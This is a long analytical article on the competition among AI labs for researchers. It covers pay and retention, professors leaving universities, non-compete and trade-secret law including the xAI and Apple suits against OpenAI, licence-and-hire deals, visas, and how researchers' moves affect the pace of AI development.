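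Meta's high pay also didn't reliably keep the people it attracted. Tulloch left after about 11 months, reportedly for Anthropic. Ning cites a count by People in AI that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Zeki, by contrast, found three arrivals per departure for 2025, though the two counts may cover different periods or jobs. Leaving a highly paid job doesn't prove that someone cares more about mission than money, because the next employer may pay just as well.

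A source told Axios that Amodei worries newer staff come for the money. Fortune put Anthropic's headcount at 2,500 in February 2026, and EconoTimes put it at about 5,300 at the end of September. If both figures are right, more than half of the staff joined in those seven months, when the stock was rising sharply, which makes his worry plausible.

Anthropic tries to screen for motive. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about trading revenue for safety, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script. In the interview, candidates also describe a moral quandary they have faced. Two former employees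 said the stock question was not always part of the process, although posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, suggest that interviewers were using it in 2025.

The question is easy to answer insincerely. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Other candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before they apply to AI companies, so the expected answer won't stay secret for long. Anthropic can't learn from the interview what a candidate would do with $40 million at stake, though someone who can describe the downside of a safety decision thoughtfully may still be a good hire.

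Employees who care about the mission also have to judge whether the company will stick to it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its IPO, commits the company to balancing shareholders' interests against the public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also creates a special class of shares that lets employees vote on certain limited matters, but the cofounders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so this gives employees only a small say. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A candidate would hear something different in a culture interview, though the filing's tone may just reflect what lawyers and investors expect.

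A resignation that brings no obvious financial gain is a clearer sign of conviction. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June 2026 and cited Google's contract with the Pentagon as the trigger. Such cases show that values can outweigh a good job, but there are too few of them to tell how often this happens.

### Being there for superintelligence, and a closing window

Many in the industry think that AI models will soon begin to improve themselves. Some researchers expect this to be the most important event of their lifetimes and want to take part in it, which could depend on where they work now. An executive recruiter told Axios that people's motives were partly money and "some ego about changing the world".

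This motive draws people towards the lab they expect to get there first, but the leader keeps changing. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025. By August 2026, Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs, the head of the testing firm Artificial Analysis told Nolan. DeepMind employees gave frustration at being behind as one of the reasons for the departures.

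The possibility that AI systems will take over more of the work of developing models also makes researchers anxious about their own future. Axios reports that some think they are running out of time to earn a premium for their expertise. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said that even clients with a lot of stock often ask, "What if that changes?"

Ning gives an economic reason to take the worry seriously. Companies pay these sums because one experienced person can prevent an expensive mistake in training, and because they fear what a rival could do with that person. The premium therefore depends on the current bottleneck in AI development, and if the bottleneck moves, a researcher with the same skills will be worth less to an employer.

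A researcher who expects AI research to be automated soon should care more about the next few years than about a long career. A guaranteed $20 million is much less than the $50 million they would earn in ten more years at $5 million a year, but more than the $15 million they would earn in three. A short career therefore favors cash. However, stock can act as insurance, because a lab that automates AI research may become far more valuable just as its researchers lose their bargaining power. The stock provides this insurance only if the researcher has joined a lab that succeeds.

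Nobody has measured how widespread this fear is, and Axios says only that "some" researchers have it. Recruiters have little reason to discourage it, since a candidate who thinks time is short is more likely to accept an offer quickly.

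## What is happening to university research?

Most of the people these labs compete for trained at universities, and the labs now hire the professors too. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said faculty departures rose sharply in 2026, according to Zhang's *Top US Professors Leave in Large Numbers for OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Giants* (2026, in Chinese), which retells a report in The Information. Universities began losing AI researchers to companies long before 2026, and most of the good data on the effects predates ChatGPT.

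### How many people have left?

In the summer of 2026, a rough count by The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors working at four leading AI companies, according to ifanr's *AI Has Sped Up Science and Is Hollowing Out Universities* (2026, in Chinese). The count includes people who joined years ago, so it doesn't mean that 80 professors left universities in 2026. Some of the professors still hold university posts.

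Eighty people would be about 0.4% of the 20,900 researchers and engineers whom Zeki Data followed at 10 AI companies. But they matter much more to universities, because each professor teaches courses and supervises doctoral students.

AI professors have been leaving for industry for years. Between 2004 and 2018, 211 left North American universities, about 14 a year, with 149 taking jobs at companies and 62 founding startups. These numbers come from a study by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, cited in the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*.

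*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, linked academic papers to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. These rates cover more than professors who resign, because the study counts people as researchers once they have published a paper. A doctoral student on the university payroll who graduates and joins Google can count as leaving academia.

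Even so, 3.4% is low compared with the 9% of engineers who leave large technology companies each year, by SignalFire's estimate. Universities could absorb a loss of that size if enough new researchers stayed, but the share who stay is shrinking. Stanford's *AI Index*, an annual collection of statistics, found that 41.6% of new AI PhDs took academic jobs in 2011 and 40.9% went to companies. In 2022, 20% stayed in academia and 70.7% went to companies. Universities would have hired as many new PhDs in 2022 as in 2011 only if the number of graduates had about doubled.

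Those figures end in the year ChatGPT came out, and more recent evidence is anecdotal. Huxiu's *The Model Generation* (2026, in Chinese), based on interviews with more than 30 people, describes a Peking University graduate from a cohort of five PhDs, four of whom joined companies that build large models. Another interviewee, a doctoral student in AI, said the dropout rate among people nearby had risen from 30% to almost 50%. One student's acquaintances aren't a representative sample, but statistics about new PhDs leave out students who drop out.

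### Resignation, leave and joint appointments

News reports often say a professor has "left" for a lab when the professor has only taken leave. The table lists eight moves reported in 2026 by Zhang, Tiku (2026), *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, and Xinzhiyuan's *Anthropic's CEO Is Getting Anxious* (2026, in Chinese).

| Professor | University and field | New employer | Reported terms |
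|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul Jain | Southern California, reinforcement learning | Google DeepMind | Leave |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford, computer science | Meta | Unclear |
| Bo Li | Illinois, computer science | Meta | Not reported |
| Jelani Nelson | Berkeley, head of the computer science division | Anthropic | Not reported |
| Chad Jones | Stanford, economics | Anthropic | Leave |
| Anton Korinek | Virginia, economics | Anthropic | Leave |
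| Alexander Imas | Chicago, economics | Google | Leave |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto, mathematics | OpenAI | Leave |

At least five of the eight are on leave, and only Jain is identified as a reinforcement learning specialist. Half aren't computer scientists. So these moves reflect the labs' demand for many other kinds of expertise more than the shortage of people who can train coding agents. Labs relieve that shortage mostly by hiring one another's staff and new PhDs.

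Whether a professor resigns or takes leave matters to the people who stay behind. After a resignation, doctoral students have to find another supervisor, but the department can use the salary to hire someone else. During leave, which usually lasts a year or two, the department has to keep the post open and may have nobody to teach the professor's specialized courses. Students told The Atlantic that some courses had suddenly stopped because the professor had gone on leave to an AI company. At Stanford's business school, Jones and a colleague, Andrew Hall, are away this year, and the dean, Sarah Soule, worries about losing faculty to the labs, as The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reported.

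Joint appointments do the least damage to teaching. Before ChatGPT was released, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time, so they could keep teaching and supervising. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) found that professors disagreed about whether such arrangements had become rarer. One at New York University said they had and blamed intense competition for talent, while others had noticed no change. Two leading reinforcement learning researchers, Sergey Levine at Berkeley and Chelsea Finn at Stanford, kept their professorships when they helped found the robotics company Physical Intelligence in 2024. Their students can still work with them, though a supervisor who owns part of a company may not want every result published.

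### Do they come back?

Gonzalez said that academics on leave should learn things at a company that no university could teach them, then bring that knowledge back to their students. But he expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry, because it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

The older data are a bit more encouraging. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the people who left for industry were still there five years later. The other 30% had presumably returned to a university or dropped out of the employment records. Fei-Fei Li, for example, took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud and returned in 2018. Liu Jing also moved from industry to academia, leaving Baidu for the Zhongguancun Academy. But pay has risen enormously since the study period, and the professors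 who took leave in 2026 haven't yet had to decide whether to return.

Universities are also recruiting, but for different skills. Palmer (2026) reports in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* that demand for philosophers of AI is growing rapidly, while the rest of the humanities job market may be worse than ever. These philosophers can teach students to think about what AI systems are and should do, but they don't replace researchers who can train those systems.

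### The computing gap

Reinforcement learning is hard for universities to study because each experiment is expensive and a convincing paper needs many of them. Researchers have to repeat runs to tell whether a method is better or its results were due to chance.

The study by Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $800,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. A CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's best-known grant for young professors, usually provides about $500,000 over five years, and most of it pays for people. Coding agents also need environments, and Fu and colleagues spent nearly $1.5 million on them.

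Buying chips isn't much easier. Huxiu reports that a student in a university lab could use 8 GPUs, while an intern at a large technology company could use 80, which cost about 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million). A doctoral student could finish the study as an intern, because 80 GPUs running continuously would supply 400,000 GPU-hours in about seven months. The university lab's 8 GPUs would need almost six years, which is too long for a doctoral student.

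Richer universities have more GPUs, but they are also far behind AI companies. In 2024 Harvard's Kempner Institute was installing one of the largest GPU clusters in academia, according to The Harvard Crimson's *'Hyped Just About Right'*. In January of that year, Meta had announced that it would buy 350,000 of the same processors.

Academics can still experiment on small models. Jain, for example, worked on reinforcement learning for small open models before joining DeepMind. But small experiments can favor the wrong method, so an academic may publish a sound result without being able to test whether it holds at the scale that matters to a lab.

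Some influential work needs little computing power. In 2023, a group led from Princeton created SWE-bench, the benchmark that labs then used for years to measure coding agents. The project required good judgement about what to measure and a large collection of real bugs. One member of the group, Yao Shunyu, was then a doctoral student and has since worked for OpenAI and Tencent. Universities can evidently still contribute to the field and train people for it, but they have trouble keeping those people.

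Universities also face a newer gap in access to the AI systems themselves. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, write that lab staff use models months ahead of the public ones. They cite OpenAI's figure that its median researcher has agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. If agents do that much useful research, a university team will fall behind even on problems that need few chips.

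### What happens to students and to published research?

Gofman and Jin found that graduates of universities that lost more AI professors founded fewer AI startups and raised less money than graduates of universities that lost fewer. The effect was significant when the professors had tenure, came from top universities or worked on deep learning. Gofman and Jin's preferred explanation is that the students learned less about AI.

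That is good evidence that professors mattered before 2018, when few people elsewhere could teach deep learning. Today a student can learn the basics from online courses, open code or a chatbot, so losing one lecturer may do less harm. But it is harder to get advice that way on which problem to work on, or a recommendation from someone who knows the field.

Researchers who move to companies also publish less. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left academia between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved between universities. This is fairer than comparing them with people who stayed put, since both groups chose to change jobs. Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry were publishing 64% fewer papers, relative to the other group. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points, or about a third. They filed more than six times as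 many patents, though from a low starting point, and earned 63% more.

Across the field, industry's share of AI researchers in the data rose from 48% to 68% between the early 2000s and about 2019, but its share of papers rose only from 27% to 32%. These figures imply that the average industry researcher went from producing about 40% as many papers as the average academic to about 22% as many.

The papers may also become less original. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature review, summarizes a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. The longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited, novel and disruptive their papers were. (A paper is disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on.) According to *The Antibiotic Warning*, in the newsletter rokosbas, the people most likely to leave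 for industry were young, highly cited and at top universities. Some may have left at the peak of their careers and would have published less remarkable work afterwards even if they had stayed.

A bigger problem with reading this as a loss of creativity is that the measures cover only published papers, and companies hold back methods that give them an advantage. A researcher whose papers have become dull may be doing their best work on a model whose training methods will never be published. The public loses either way, but secrecy is easier to reverse than a real decline in ideas.

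Older studies raised concerns that companies were taking over academic publishing. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that the share of leading-conference papers with an industry author grew from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and that industry's share of the largest AI models grew from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Companies still build almost all the largest models, but some have begun to withdraw from AI conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with industry authors at five AI conferences had fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that industry-funded papers had declined by 14% as a share of the total since 2020, while other researchers engaged with them more. Companies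 can now get wide attention by publishing on their own websites, without peer review. However, industry papers increased sharply at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

### What companies give back

Companies produce public research too. Google published the Transformer, and DeepMind's AlphaFold gave biologists more than 200 million predicted protein structures. Companies also do much of their published work with universities. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that 27.65% of papers on language processing had at least one industry author, but only 2.68% came from industry alone, so about nine in ten papers with an industry author also had an author from outside industry.

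Some of this help supports open research. A doctoral student supervised by Koyejo developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, and the Marin project relied on chips from Google. But joint papers depend on what the company will release, and that can change quickly, as it did when DeepMind tightened its publication rules. Andy Konwinski, a cofounder of Databricks, is urging academics to avoid big technology companies and publish openly, The Information (2026) reported. Doing so would protect their ability to publish, but they would still need someone to pay for their chips.

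Labs also supply tools. In July 2026 OpenAI announced plans to give 100,000 university researchers free access to its frontier models and to Codex. *AI × LEARNING* (2026), a digest from Duke Kunshan University, described both this offer and OpenAI's hiring of undergraduate organizers as campus recruiting. The offer may be recruiting, but it is also very useful. A mathematician or biologist could gain more from a free frontier model than from another colleague. A reinforcement learning researcher gains less, because studying how training works means changing a model's parameters, which access to a finished product doesn't allow. Researchers with enough chips can do that with open-weight models.

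Teaching is harder to hand over to companies. They train interns and new employees well, on better equipment than universities have, but they choose people who have already shown promise. SignalFire found that new graduates made up only 7% of hires at large technology companies in 2024, less than half their share in 2019. Beginners still need teachers, including the many who will never work at a lab. Universities can probably find lecturers for introductory courses, but advanced courses and doctoral supervision are at greater risk because companies want the people who can offer them.

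Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, on Schneier on Security, that universities should invest in strong institutions rather than individual stars. This seems right, because the top 1% of industry researchers already earned about $1.5 million a year more than their academic counterparts in 2021. Shared computing clusters and permanent engineers would also remain when a professor left.

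Companies contribute least to independent criticism. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities can't compete at the frontier and should concentrate on judging research, checking whether it can be reproduced, and acting as a counterweight to private interests. But critics need to understand the systems they criticize, and many of the people who understand them are joining the companies that build them.

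Employers can stop the academics they hire from publishing. Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers wouldn't let them publish. Carson declined to name the companies, so nobody can check how common this is. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, said its research produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude, but Pamela Mishkin, who used to lead economic research at OpenAI, said such data can't show whether an employer is about to replace a worker with an agent. Finding that out requires studying the employer, which an outside economist can do without a lab's permission.

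The prospect of a job at an AI lab can influence academics who never take one. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, said that most people on the floor of his former office at MIT had some thought of working for Anthropic in the future. Casper has promised never to work for a big technology company, but would accept money from AI labs through a third party, partly because federal science funding has become uncertain.

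## What limits the movement of researchers and of what they know?

A researcher who resigns from OpenAI in San Francisco can legally start work at Anthropic the next day, but one who resigns from Google DeepMind in London may have to wait up to a year, on full pay. In either city, researchers can use the skills they learned in the old job but not the old employer's secrets. Two American judges considered this distinction in 2026.

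### Agreements not to join a competitor

A non-compete clause is an employee's promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce these clauses since the nineteenth century. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession", with a few exceptions. The main one allows someone who sells a business, such as a startup founder, to promise the buyer not to compete with it. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to add an exception for narrow restrictions on employees. Since 2024 the code has also covered contracts signed outside California, although courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

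Employers can't legally agree not to recruit one another's staff. In 2010 the US Department of Justice accused Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies of making such agreements, in breach of antitrust law. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a suit by their employees.

British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and is no broader than necessary. DeepMind reportedly holds some AI researchers to non-competes of six to 12 months and keeps paying their normal salaries, according to Nolan. That is a long time in this field. A researcher who began a 12-month non-compete when OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 would still have been bound by it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

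It isn't clear how many people these clauses cover. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, posted in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and non-competes. He had an interest in the matter because Microsoft was hiring from DeepMind. Few researchers are likely to challenge a clause in court, since they are being paid to wait and the wait might end before the case did. In November 2025, the British government asked for views on reforming non-competes. The options included banning them and limiting their length.

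The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, adopted a national ban on noncompete agreements in April 2024. A Texas court blocked it that August, before it took effect, and the agency voted to drop its appeal in September 2025, according to Brightmine's *Federal Noncompete Rule Is Dead But FTC Continues Enforcement*. The FTC removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026 (Federal Trade Commission, 2026).

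The FTC now takes action against individual employers, such as the pet cremation company Gateway Services (Steptoe, *FTC abandons national noncompete rule but employer compliance risks remain*). Its warning letters have concentrated on healthcare, according to Linklaters' *FTC shifts from blanket employee non-compete ban to case-by-case enforcement*, so AI labs don't seem to be a priority. State law therefore matters most. New York courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable, and Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, allows them for employees who earn above a certain amount. A lab could restrict its New York staff more than people doing the same job in San Francisco.

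### What a departing researcher may take

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can seek damages and an injunction (a court order to stop) against anyone who improperly takes, reveals or uses it, but can't claim an employee's general skill as a trade secret.

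A researcher who moves to a rival after two years of training coding agents can bring the habit of reading through successful attempts for signs of cheating, and a sense of what a run looks like before it fails. They can also use anything public, such as the training settings that Khatri and colleagues published. But they can't legally take the old lab's code, its private environments or the file that lists its reward settings. They can't rewrite that file from memory either, because the law also protects memorized secrets.

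Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. A researcher's former lab may have spent months finding out that a popular way of scoring half-finished bug fixes ruins large training runs. That discovery could well be a trade secret. But if a new colleague suggests the method, the researcher can say it sounds like a bad idea, and the former lab will probably never find out. Much of the tacit knowledge that makes these researchers expensive is like this, so trade-secret law does little to stop it from moving between labs.

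Some American courts have stopped people from taking a job on the grounds that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. California courts reject that argument. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also forbids judges to restrict someone's employment merely because of what that person knows. Judges need evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret.

### What the courts have decided

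xAI's suit against OpenAI bears most directly on reinforcement learning. xAI sued in September 2025, alleging that its staff had taken source code and other secrets with them to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, and xAI tried again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the new version focused on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted secrets about its Grok 4 model because it was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training techniques that Li understood. OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that it had never acquired any xAI secrets.

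Lin dismissed the case for good on June 15, 2026. She ruled that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential or that its engineers knew he might have done so. A "confidential" label on the first page of the slides wasn't enough to sustain the claim, the law firm MBHB notes in *Apple v. OpenAI*. The ruling is sensible, because the opposite one would have made ordinary job interviews legally risky for employers. But it also lets a lab learn about a rival's methods by interviewing the people who use them. A good interviewer can probably learn something even from a careful candidate who never takes the job.

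xAI also sued Li himself, alleging that he had copied confidential files. He denies wrongdoing. Early in that case, the court issued a temporary order that restricted him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. So even in California, evidence of copying can delay a move that a non-compete could not.

Apple's suit against OpenAI is about hardware, but it also concerns recruitment. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley explained that hiring them was legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if the company was using confidential documents they had taken.

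Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) accuses Chang Liu, an engineer, of keeping a work laptop, exploiting a bug to get into Apple's network after he left, and downloading dozens of confidential files. It also accuses Tang Yew Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer and a former Apple vice president, of telling candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "Actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". Apple says Tan and his colleagues gave new hires an internal Apple document about its security checks for departing employees. In August, Apple alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

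OpenAI denies the allegations. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), it blames Apple for leaving former employees with access to Apple's files, and says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' secrets. OpenAI published messages in which Apple staff asked Liu technical questions after he had left Apple, the last of them in March 2026. The messages support OpenAI's claim that Apple's staff were careless, but they don't explain the alleged downloads or the request for parts.

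At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). But he called Apple's request to inspect every device that held its secrets a "huge ask". OpenAI agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices and not to use the disputed secrets, Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*.

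OpenAI in turn accused a former employee who had returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence to support this. The jury trial isn't due until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

Apple's lawsuit has got further than xAI's did, probably because Apple alleges specific downloads and written instructions, while xAI's last complaint rested mainly on one presentation. The injunction Apple requested would restrict what its former employees can use at OpenAI but wouldn't remove them from their jobs.

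Taking files can also be a crime. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China.

### Hiring a startup's team without buying the startup

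A large company that wants a whole team can come to terms with the team's employer. A typical licence-and-hire deal works like this:

1. The large company pays the startup for a licence to its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can keep using the technology and license it to others.
2. The startup passes much of the money on to its investors and, depending on the terms, to employees who own shares.
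3. The founders and selected researchers resign and join the large company, which gives them new salaries and stock.
4. The startup carries on with a new chief executive, the remaining staff, its product and whatever cash is left.

A deal that combines a non-exclusive licence with hiring can avoid an automatic merger review. Companies in the United States must notify the government before they buy voting shares or assets worth more than roughly $130 million, and then wait, usually for at least 30 days. Neither the licence nor the hiring normally counts as buying an asset, so the new team can start work almost at once. Regulators can still investigate afterwards, because the law against anticompetitive acquisitions applies whether or not a company had to notify them. But by then the researchers have moved, and a court can't easily order them to go back.

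Google has made two of the best-known licence-and-hire deals. Meta's deal with Scale AI had a similar result, but Meta bought 49% of the company instead. The shares reportedly carried no votes, which may have kept that purchase outside the notification rules too.

| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, cofounder Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of some 130 staff | A chatbot company that turned to other developers' models |
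| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Alexandr Wang and a small number of colleagues | A data company that soon lost business from Google and OpenAI |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 people in all | The product and about 250 staff |

Google took no stake in Windsurf (Invezz, *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions*), so it has no share in what the company became. A buyer can also lose the people it hires, as Google did when Shazeer, who had come from Character.AI, left for OpenAI.

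Ordinary employees have fared very differently from one deal to the next. TechCrunch reported that about half of what Google paid in the Windsurf deal went to investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired. Many of the employees Google didn't hire, especially recent recruits, expected to get nothing. Cognition, which bought the rest of Windsurf three days later, gave every employee a share of the proceeds and waived the usual wait for stock to vest. Within a month, Cognition had laid off 30 of them and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so.

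Scale's employees fared better at first, since those with vested stock received a payout and kept their shares. A month later the company cut about 200 jobs, 14% of its staff. Under the chip company Nvidia's $20 billion licence-and-hire deal with Groq in December 2025, most of Groq's employees were to move to Nvidia and be paid for their shares, according to Axios. Such deals can therefore pay ordinary staff as well as founders. But ordinary staff have little influence over the terms, and the founders who do have influence may already be negotiating their own next jobs.

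Regulators have examined these deals but done little to stop them, and they appear not to have undone any. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority went furthest in its 2024 review of Microsoft and Inflection AI. It decided that hiring most of a company's team and licensing its technology could amount to a merger, but cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. In the United States, the FTC looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and a similar one between Amazon and the startup Adept, and Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Department of Justice was examining Google's deal with Character.AI.

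### Visas and travel restrictions

Researchers from abroad also need permission to work. Many of those in the United States hold an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers that is tied to one employer. They can start a new job as soon as the new employer files a petition, so moving between two large labs involves little waiting. Quitting without another job is riskier, because they usually have only 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. That makes it harder to resign and start a company than to join a rival.

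In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for 12 months. The immigration agency later said the charge didn't apply to people already in the country who changed employers. The charge is small compared with a senior researcher's pay at a frontier lab, but it is more than a year's salary for most postdoctoral researchers at universities.

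AI labs can't solve every immigration problem with money. Kai Chen, a Canadian who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, had to leave the United States in 2025 after 12 years there because the government denied Chen a green card.

China has reportedly restricted travel abroad by people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported the same month that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to the company's owner. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, the authorities stopped two cofounders of the agent startup Manus from leaving China while reviewing the company's sale to Meta.

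These accounts rely mostly on unnamed sources and don't show how many researchers the restrictions affect. China welcomes researchers who return, as Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu did. But because of the restrictions, a researcher in California who is thinking of joining a Chinese company may have to consider whether they could leave again.

### Does the law explain the job-hopping?

In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson made the classic argument that a technology region benefits when non-competes are not enforced. He compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, which had been at least as strong in the 1970s but then fell behind. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, so engineers in California could take tacit knowledge to competitors and new companies. Each employer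 lost something when its engineers left but gained from the people it hired, and the region as a whole did better. Gilson thought no single company would have chosen such a rule, because each would prefer to keep its own staff while hiring everyone else's. California had adopted it in the 1870s for reasons unrelated to technology.

That comparison was between two places that differed in many other ways. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of the argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using monthly government survey data from 1994 to 2001 on how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. Living in Silicon Valley raised the monthly rate by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly 40% of the average. Rates were similarly high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law, and not just the Valley's culture,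 contributed to the difference.

Outside the computer industry, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, although the same law covered them. The economists attributed the difference to computer makers buying parts from many small companies that were all trying to improve the same component. When one of these companies found a better design, it made sense for engineers to move there quickly.

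A later study gives better evidence of cause and effect. Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that inventors in Michigan then changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states. The effect was largest for people in narrow technical fields. Reinforcement learning is such a field, so its researchers may be especially affected by non-competes.

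Still, Gilson's argument about the Silicon Valley of the 1990s depends on many companies, including new ones, that can use what a departing engineer knows. Only a handful of frontier labs can use experience of the largest training runs, and a new company needs a great deal of money to join them. It is unclear whether the spread of know-how among so few labs speeds up the field as a whole.

The law also can't explain why some California labs keep people so much better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, yet Zeki's figures suggest that OpenAI lost a much larger share of its researchers and engineers in 2025. Google DeepMind would be a better test of whether non-competes hold people back, because it employs researchers in both London and California. If they do, its London staff should leave for rivals less often than its California staff, after allowing for differences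 in pay and in the number of other labs nearby. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

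## Do researchers' moves change the pace of AI development?

When a researcher leaves one lab for another, the new employer usually speeds up and the old one slows down. The pace of the whole field changes much less, and it can change in either direction. A move can do five different things:

| Effect | What happens | Total pace of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting work | The researcher does for one lab what they used to do for another | Hardly changes |
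| Matching | The researcher gets more computing power, or a more suitable problem | Rises, or falls if the match is worse |
| Spreading know-how | The new lab learns something that the old lab still knows | Rises, if the new lab can use it |
| Disruption | The old team loses time replacing the person and relearning what they knew | Falls for a while |
| Drawing people in | High pay and publicity bring in people from universities and other fields | Rises once they have learned the work |

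A single move often combines several of these. OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, a post-training specialist, to run enterprise sales, which took him out of research and was a very poor match for his expertise. A DeepMind researcher who sits out a 12-month non-compete contributes nothing to any lab's research during that time.

### A simple model of research output

How much an extra researcher adds depends on whether there is enough computing power for more experiments. Suppose that

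output = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

where L is the number of researchers and K is the computing power. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. Doubling the researchers gives 1 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 1.33. Ten times as many researchers gives 1.82, and no number of them gives more than 2, because the 0.5/K term doesn't shrink. To double its output, the lab has to double its chips as well.

If a tenth of one lab's researchers moved to an otherwise identical lab, the second lab would produce 4.8% more and the first 5.3% less. Their combined output would fall by about 0.25%, because one lab would have too few chips for its staff and the other too many. A transfer of that size could decide which lab leads, but it would barely affect their combined output.

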